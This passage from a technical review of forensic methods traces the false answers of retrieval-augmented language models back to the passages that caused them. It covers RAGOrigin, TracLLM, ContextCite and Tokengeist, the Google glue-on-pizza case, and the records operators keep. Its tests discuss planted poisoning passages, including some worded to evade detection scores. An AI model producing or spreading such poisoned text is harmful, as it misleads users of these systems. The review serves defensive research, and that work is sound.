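On a machine with eight A800 graphics processors working in parallel, RAGOrigin took 1.3 to 2.2 seconds per case, while answering a question took about 1.3 seconds. Fees for the commercial model were at most $0.0004 per case. The method is fast mainly because it tests a few whole blocks and then scores each candidate alone, without sampling combinations.

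On Natural Questions, accuracy stayed between 0.98 and 1.00 when the researchers enlarged the collection to 16.7 million texts, varied the number of planted passages from 5 to 50, reworded the question, or added ten relevant passages per question between the false answer and the investigation. This last test matters because a shop's collection may well change before anyone looks into a complaint.

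ContextCite's accuracy on Natural Questions was only 0.64–0.76, and AttriBoT's was 0.53–0.69. The researchers planted five passages per question, and this repetition is a more likely cause of the low accuracy than the one the RAGOrigin paper gives, which is that both methods rely on a single measure of contribution. RAGOrigin's effect score is also a single measure, and it reached 0.89–1.00 on its own.

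### Relevance as evidence of responsibility

Only one of RAGOrigin's three scores takes the false answer into account. Similarity and relevance would be the same if the customer had complained about an entirely different answer to the same question. Even so, each does well alone on Natural Questions:

| Score used to split the candidates | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Similarity only | 0.90–1.00 |
| Relevance only | 0.92–1.00 |
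| Effect only | 0.89–1.00 |
| All three, standardised | 0.98–1.00 |

Zhang and colleagues justify the two relevance measures on the grounds that a planted passage can only influence the answer if the search returns it, so an attacker has to make it resemble the expected question. This is a good reason to ignore passages far down the ranking. But among the passages already in the context, one that is more similar to the question doesn't necessarily have a larger effect on the answer. An unusually close match is better evidence that someone wrote the passage for this question than that the passage caused the answer.

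That evidence can still identify planted passages when the effect score fails. In one test, the planted passages produced the false answer only together, as in case 2, so scoring each passage alone was uninformative. RAGOrigin still reached 0.96–1.00 across the five datasets. In another test, the researchers worded passages to defeat the effect score. That score fell, but similarity and relevance stayed high enough to identify the passages, and accuracy was at least 0.99.

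The same evidence counts against genuine passages that answer the question well. In another test on Natural Questions, the researchers simulated an attacker with full access to the collection by deleting every passage that stated the correct answer. The share of genuine passages that RAGOrigin wrongly flagged fell from as much as 3% to zero. This suggests that most of the passages it had wrongly flagged contained the correct answer, like the current policy in the refund example.

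No attacker has matched outdated pages, jokes or misread pages to the question, so similarity and relevance provide no evidence that these sources are responsible for the answer. These two measures still make up two-thirds of the score.

### A suspect group in every case

RAGOrigin uses k-means to split the passages into two groups and always flags one group, even when no passage has a real effect. Standardising makes this worse because it stretches tiny differences in the effect score to the same scale as large ones. If the shop's assistant had learned the 90-day rule in training, RAGOrigin would still flag some pages, probably those most relevant to refunds.

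The forced split also causes errors when every candidate is planted. In one variant, the researchers skipped the block tests and clustered only the passages the search returned. Accuracy fell to between 0.20 and 0.60 for five of the nine kinds and to 0.68 for a sixth, but stayed at 0.99 or above for the other three.

For four kinds, the accuracy and the share of missed passages add up to exactly 1. This would happen if all the retrieved passages were planted and the clustering misclassified some as genuine. The block tests avoid this problem by adding genuine passages to the comparison.

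In the discussion section of the RAGOrigin paper, Zhang and colleagues address errors that nobody planted. They run the empty-context check, and if the model repeats the false answer, they attribute the error to the model instead of the collection. They collected 100 errors per dataset that occurred without planted passages, and the check identified 97% of them.

The 97% also means that the model repeated nearly all of these errors without any passages, so the test included few errors that depended on an outdated or misread page. For such errors, the model's reply without passages would differ from the false answer, and RAGOrigin would then flag a group of passages as planted.

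RAGForensics uses a different check, after the flagged passages are deleted. If the assistant still gives the false answer, Zhang and colleagues conclude that no attack caused it. If the assistant had misread a policy page, that conclusion would be correct, but the page that caused the answer would still be in the collection.

Genuine passages that agree with one another can also look planted. Chen and colleagues' method, TRACE, uses gradients to find words that strongly influence the model in several retrieved passages at once. In a balanced setting, it raised a false alarm for 13% of contexts with nothing planted. When at least three genuine passages supported the correct answer, it raised one in 20 of 51 trials (39%). Chen and colleagues acknowledge that TRACE alone can't determine whether such agreement is harmless.

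Both collection-wide methods also rely on honest complaints. If someone reported a correct answer as false, the method would look for the passages behind it and could flag genuine ones for deletion. Zhang and colleagues recommend that a person check the flagged passages before anyone removes them.

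## False answers that nobody planted, and models whose internals are closed

Most of the tests so far used text that someone wrote to produce a particular false answer. False answers can also come from outdated pages and jokes, which weren't written for that purpose, or from the model's own mistakes when every retrieved passage is true. Deletion scores work the same way in all these cases, but a high score doesn't always mean the passage should be deleted.

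### Four ordinary causes

Small changes to the refund example produce each kind of error. The false answer of 90 days again has probability 0.9 when the passage or passages that cause it are in the context and 0.1 otherwise. The cause may be an old policy page or a forum comment that gives the 90-day limit as a joke. The model may also misread the current page, "Refunds are open for 30 days, exchanges for 90 days", or combine "Refunds are open for 30 days" with "members get triple", although the second passage is about loyalty points.

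| Cause of the false answer | Leave-one-out score | Single-passage score | Shapley value | ContextCite's ideal weight | A perfect entailment check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The only outdated page | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 4.39 | Returns the page |
| A joke | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 4.39 | Returns the joke |
| The current page, misread | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 4.39 | Returns nothing |
| Two true pages, wrongly combined | 0.8 each | 0.1 each | 0.4 each | 2.20 each | Returns nothing |

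The causal scores are the same for the outdated page, the joke and the misread page, so someone has to read the passage to find out what went wrong. An entailment check helps distinguish a false source from a misreading, but not a joke from an outdated rule.

Deleting the old page or the joke is a sensible repair. Deleting the misread page also stops the false answer, but the shop then loses its statement of the current limit. The shop can lose that statement the same way when the model wrongly combines two pages, because the correct refund page scores as high as the page on loyalty points. Rewording is better in both cases. The shop can change "members get triple" to "members get triple loyalty points" and measure the false answer's probability again. If it falls to 0.1, the shop has identified the ambiguous wording and tested the repair.

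Signed gradient scores can miss a page that the model misread. A contrastive gradient of "90" against "30" would probably give the "90" on the page a positive score and the "30" a negative one. These two scores may cancel out when we add up the scores of all the words on the page. Scoring the page's two clauses separately would avoid this.

### Glue on pizza

In 2024, Google answered the search "cheese not sticking to pizza" with advice to add glue to the sauce. Wang and colleagues trace this advice to a Reddit joke that recommended mixing in about an eighth of a cup of Elmer's glue. Google scaled back its AI answers after the incident, according to the headline of a *Washington Post* article from 30 May 2024 that they cite.

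To rebuild the case, they downloaded 303 comments from the Reddit discussion and used TracLLM with Llama-3.1-8B to find the one comment most responsible for the answer. TracLLM returned the joke. Because it was looking for a single comment, it kept only half of the remaining comments in each round. With 303 comments, this takes up to nine rounds, and a wrong choice in any of them would have eliminated the joke.

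Nobody wrote these comments for an experiment, so the case is more realistic than most tests with planted passages. It's also easy, because the advice is so unusual that a search for the word "glue" would probably have found the comment too. Wang and colleagues don't state whether Llama also recommended glue or only scored Google's answer. If it only scored the answer, the result shows which comment made Google's words most likely for Llama.

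Wang and colleagues studied a reconstruction of the case, not the original system. Google's answer came from its own model, Gemini, and the researchers chose the context themselves rather than using a record of what Gemini had received. Their result can't rule out that Gemini's context also contained another page that repeated the joke. It shows that TracLLM can find such a comment among hundreds of others, and it makes the usual account of the incident more plausible.

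### Tests on ordinary questions

Wang and colleagues also tested TracLLM on neutral statements, such as a claim about the best thing to do in San Francisco. When they placed these in a 10,000-word context and asked about them, TracLLM found 96% of the passages containing them. After the researchers deleted the five passages TracLLM returned for each question, the share of answers containing the statements' content fell from about 75% to zero. So TracLLM doesn't depend on the conspicuous instructions used in many attacks, though the researchers had inserted the text here too.

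Another test of TracLLM used no planted text. Llama-3.1-8B answered questions from Natural Questions using 50 retrieved passages, and TracLLM picked the passage that contributed most to each answer. GPT-4o-mini judged that this passage supported the answer in 77% of cases. The other 23% could include misreadings, answers that needed two passages, answers from training and mistakes by TracLLM. The test doesn't separate these possibilities.

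Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested their idea that an answer is less likely to be right when the passages that caused it don't support it. Llama-3-8B answered 1,000 questions each from HotpotQA and Natural Questions, and ContextCite scored the sentences of the context using 256 deletions. The researchers turned each question and answer into a statement, gave the model only the highest-scored sentences, and asked whether it could conclude that the statement was true. For HotpotQA, they included the full text of each short document containing one of these sentences. They used the model's probability of replying "yes" to measure confidence in the answer.

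They evaluated this measure by its AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher value than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. On both datasets, the AUC was substantially higher with the selected text than with the full context.

The selected text is also much shorter, and models often overlook information in long contexts. Since the comparison was only with the full context, some or all of the improvement may come from shortening the text. Selecting the same amount of text by similarity to the answer would have been a useful control.

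This check is also more useful for catching misreadings than false sources. If the model is given only the misread policy page, it may correctly apply the 90 days to exchanges this time. If it is given only an outdated page that states a 90-day limit, it would approve the false answer because the page supports it. Errors from false sources were probably rare in the experiment, because the questions came with articles or documents meant to contain the correct answer.

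The same limitation applies to using ContextCite to shorten the context. Cohen-Wang and colleagues kept only the highest-scored text and had the model answer again, which improved its average F1 on both datasets. But if an outdated page caused the first answer, it would score high and be kept, and it could cause the same answer again.

None of these tests uses a collection of ordinary false answers whose responsible passages are known. *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2025) sorts errors into types, but an error's type does not identify the passage that caused it. Such a collection is difficult to build because nobody knows the causes in advance. Annotators could change a passage and see whether the answer changes, but labels made this way would favour methods that also measure the effects of deletions.

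### People who check answers

In the user study by Radevski and colleagues, poor highlights made people less accurate but still saved them about eight seconds per answer compared with no highlights, so people may have relied on the highlights instead of reading the rest of the text. Each of the 12 participants worked with good highlights, poor highlights and no highlights, and the researchers balanced the order so that practice would not favour any condition.

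The participants judged whether an answer was correct according to the context. By that standard, "refunds are open for 90 days" is correct if the context contains only the old policy. The study therefore measures how well people detect misreadings and unsupported answers, but not whether highlights help them notice a false source. Because the highlights marked supporting sentences, a misread page might have had none. Radevski and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Slobodkin and colleagues in which attribution cut fact-checking work by up to half and sentences were the most efficient unit.

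For the people who run or use these systems, a more basic problem is finding out which stage failed. For *RAGTrace*, Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2025) interviewed four language model researchers and eight experts in other fields who often used such models. The interviewees struggled to tell whether a wrong answer arose because the search had missed the right information or because the model had misinterpreted it. A causal score gives only part of the answer. If the old policy page scores high, the shop still has to check whether the current page was also in the context. If it was missing, the search also needs fixing.

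### Passages behind earlier text

Suppose an assistant writes, "She was born in 1990. She is 34." The birth year comes from a retrieved biography, but the age follows from the first sentence, so the biography scores close to zero for "34", as with the lamp's return date in the refund example.

The full effect of the biography includes its effect on the first sentence. If $e$ stands for what the model might write first, then the probability of "34" with a set of passages $S$ is

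$$p(\text{34} \mid S) = \sum_e p(e \mid S)\; p(\text{34} \mid e, S)$$

A deletion test with the first sentence held fixed measures only the change in the last factor. Suppose the model writes "1990" with probability 0.9 when it has the biography and 0.1 when it doesn't. Whether or not it has the biography, it then gives the age as 34 with probability 0.9 if it wrote "1990" and 0.05 if it wrote any other year.

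| | Biography present | Biography deleted | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| "1990" in the first sentence | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| "34", with the first sentence held fixed | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| "34", with both sentences written anew | 0.815 | 0.135 | 0.68 |

The full effect is the product of the effects at the two steps, 0.8 × 0.85, where 0.85 is the difference between 0.9 and 0.05. An investigator can therefore trace "34" to "1990" and then "1990" to the biography. This multiplication works only if the biography does not also affect the age directly.

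Someone born in 1990 turns 36 in 2026, so an assistant that writes "She is 34" at the end of that year is wrong. The biography is correct, and the model probably used 2024 as the current year. Tracing the answer leads to a true source, so the investigator also has to check each step between the source and the answer.

When a model reasons in writing before it answers, its final response is often a condensed version of its thoughts, as Cohen-Wang and colleagues note. A false answer may then trace back to a thought such as "the customer has 90 days", and the investigator has to score that thought against the retrieved passages. If the provider hides the thoughts, the investigator can't take this intermediate step.

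### Tracing an agent's conversation

An agent may call a tool, restate the result and act on its own restatement many turns later. *Tokengeist* (Tang, Barke and Agarwal, 2026) describes an airline's agent that tells a customer that travel insurance will provide a full refund. This claim follows from the agent's earlier decision that the customer was eligible, which it based on a health reason the customer had given and an insurance entry from a database. When the researchers scored all earlier turns once for the claim, the top result was a confirmation that the booking had been cancelled, which doesn't mention insurance eligibility.

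Their method, Tokengeist, repeats the scoring at each earlier turn:

1. It scores all earlier sentences for the statement in question, using an existing attribution method. Each turn gets the score of its highest-scored sentence.
2. It keeps the three highest-scored turns.
3. If the user wrote a turn, or it contains the system's instructions, the search stops there.
4. If a turn is a tool's result, the search continues from the agent's turn that called the tool.
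5. If the agent wrote a turn, the method returns to the first step and looks for the sources of that turn.

The search goes back at most eight steps. Tokengeist then removes any link whose score is less than 85% of the strongest link's score at the same turn.

To test this, Tang and colleagues built MTCABench, which has 3,970 statements from 685 conversations, most of them with airline and retail agents. Four language models annotated which earlier turns each statement depended on, and three of the researchers reviewed a sample of 100 annotations. The final labels were decided by majority vote among three of the models. The table shows results for conversations from TauBench, the larger of the benchmark's two parts. The attention scores come from Llama-3.1-8B, and the similarity scores are averaged over four models.

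| Attribution method | F1 for turns, scoring once | F1 for turns, Tokengeist | Original sources found, scoring once | Original sources found, Tokengeist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attention | 24.4 | 67.8 | 18.6% | 89.1% |
| AT2 | 22.1 | 60.6 | 21.0% | 88.0% |
| AttnTrace | 22.3 | 31.2 | 35.5% | 76.8% |
| Similarity in meaning | 18.9 | 26.3 | 39.8% | 76.5% |

The last two columns overstate how much Tokengeist helps someone looking for a false document. They count only user messages and system instructions as original sources, but a document that an agent retrieves arrives as a tool result. The F1 for turns includes tool results. It also penalises wrong turns, which explains why AttnTrace and similarity score much worse on it despite finding most of the original sources.

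The fixed rule that links a tool's result to the call that requested it accounts for roughly a third to half of the gain in correctly identified links between turns. On TauBench, the rule adds at most four percentage points to the share of original sources found, so nearly all of that gain comes from repeating the attribution.

The labels record where information appears to come from to someone reading the conversation. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that the labels don't measure what caused the model's output. As a partial check, they also used ContextCite, which measures how deletions affect the output. Its F1 for links was 65.1 to 67.0, compared with 65.7 to 73.0 for average attention with Tokengeist.

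MTCABench also comes closer to testing ordinary errors than the question-answering experiments do. It includes statements that were wrong or unsupported, for instance because the model chose the wrong value from relevant text. Tang and colleagues report that tracing back through the conversation substantially improved the search for where a wrong value entered. But the benchmark's labels, too, come mainly from models that read the transcript, and nobody tested whether correcting the labelled turn would have corrected the statement.

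Tracing must be repeated for every turn the agent wrote. With three sources per turn and eight steps, this can require on the order of $3^8$, or 6,561, scoring runs in the worst case, although in practice different paths often lead back to the same turns. Each run takes one forward pass with average attention and many with AttnTrace.

### When the provider gives no probabilities

Many deletion methods need the probability of a fixed answer. *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization* describes its method as suitable for commercial models because it needs only token log-probabilities. But some services don't provide these, and a service that reports them only for newly generated tokens can't score the fixed answer unless the model happens to generate it again.

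One can instead delete a passage, ask the question many times and count how often the model still gives the false answer. At temperature 1, the model chooses each token with the probability it computed, so the fraction of runs that give the false answer estimates that answer's probability. At temperature 0, the model always chooses the most probable token, so the count would not show a drop in the false answer's probability if it remained the most probable answer.

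Large effects can be detected with few replies. If a false answer appears in nine of ten replies with a page and one of ten without it, chance is an unlikely explanation. Ten replies with the full context and ten with each of 20 passages removed in turn make 210 in total. A smaller effect, such as a probability of 0.7 versus 0.5, requires about 90 replies per context for an 80% chance of detection by the usual formula, or 1,890 in total. Testing many passages also increases the risk that one appears influential by chance, so the highest-ranked passages need a second test with new replies.

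Unlike scoring a fixed answer, repeated sampling has the model write everything anew, including its reasoning, so the result also includes effects that pass through earlier text. In the example of the woman's age, repeated sampling would measure the full effect of 0.68.

The investigator still has to decide which replies count as the same answer. Wang and colleagues used BLEU, a measure of how many words and word sequences two texts share, to compare new replies from GPT-4o-mini with the original one. With three planted instructions per document, deleting the five passages TracLLM ranked highest cut the rate of the false answer from 75% to zero. But BLEU can mislead when one word matters. "Refunds are open for 30 days" shares five of its six words with the false answer. In the refund case, it would be better to check whether each reply gives 90 days as the limit.

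### An open model as a stand-in

An investigator can also give the context and the closed model's answer to an open model and compute the scores there. As with AttriBoT's small models, the scores can be misleading if the open model lacks knowledge that the closed model learned in training. The risk is probably greater here, because the two models may differ in training data as well as size.

Tang and colleagues used this approach for all the TauBench results in the table. GPT-4.1 wrote the agent's turns, and smaller open models computed the scores. To check whether using different models affected the results, the researchers had Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each write the agent's turns again and trace its own text. Tokengeist still did better than scoring once, and the ranking of the attribution methods stayed the same. With Llama and average attention on TauBench, Tokengeist raised the F1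 for turns from 38.5 to 69.9 on Llama's own text and from 24.4 to 67.8 on GPT-4.1's.

This shows that the comparison between methods doesn't depend on using a stand-in, but finding out whether Llama relies on the same passages as GPT-4.1 would require testing both models on the same conversations. The two sets of figures also cover different statements, because a rewritten conversation could be scored only where it stayed close to the original. That left 398 of the 3,099 TauBench statements for Llama and 319 for Qwen.

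AttnTrace successfully traced GPT-5's answers using Llama-3.1-8B's attention weights, but this doesn't show that it can trace false answers nobody planted. Planted passages usually contain the false answer, so two very different models may both connect that answer with the same text. They are less likely to agree when the false answer comes from one model misreading a page.

A reasonable approach is to use the stand-in only to select suspect passages. The investigator can then delete the few highest-ranked passages, first one by one and then together, and sample new replies from the closed model. This needs far fewer replies than testing every passage, and the final evidence comes from the model that gave the false answer. If deleting all the suspect passages doesn't change the answer, the stand-in may have missed the source, or the closed model may be able to produce the false answer without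 any passage.

### Records needed to repeat the test

All of these tests depend on recreating the original input. An operator who wants to investigate false answers later should store the following for each answer:

- **The passages:** the exact text that the model received, with each passage's source and version. A link isn't enough, because the page may have changed since.
- **Their order:** the position of each passage in the input.
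- **The full prompt:** the system's instructions, the customer's question, any rewritten search query, earlier messages, and the date if the system supplies it.
- **The model version:** a product name such as "GPT-4o-mini" may refer to different versions over time.
- **The sampling settings:** the temperature, any other limits on which tokens the model can choose, and the random seed if the service offers one.
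- **The output:** the exact answer and, for agents and reasoning models, all available intermediate text, tool calls and tool results.

Before deleting anything, the investigator should run the stored input several times unchanged. If the false answer rarely returns, deletions can't make it much rarer, so their effect will be hard to measure. The false answer may have been an unlikely sample, or the provider may have changed something that the record doesn't cover.

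These records can contain customers' messages and private documents, so the operator needs to control access to them and limit how long it keeps them. That limit also determines how long after an answer the operator can investigate a complaint about it. If the provider withdraws the model version before the operator investigates, the operator can still run the stored input on another model, but the result will be evidence about that model rather than the one that gave the answer.
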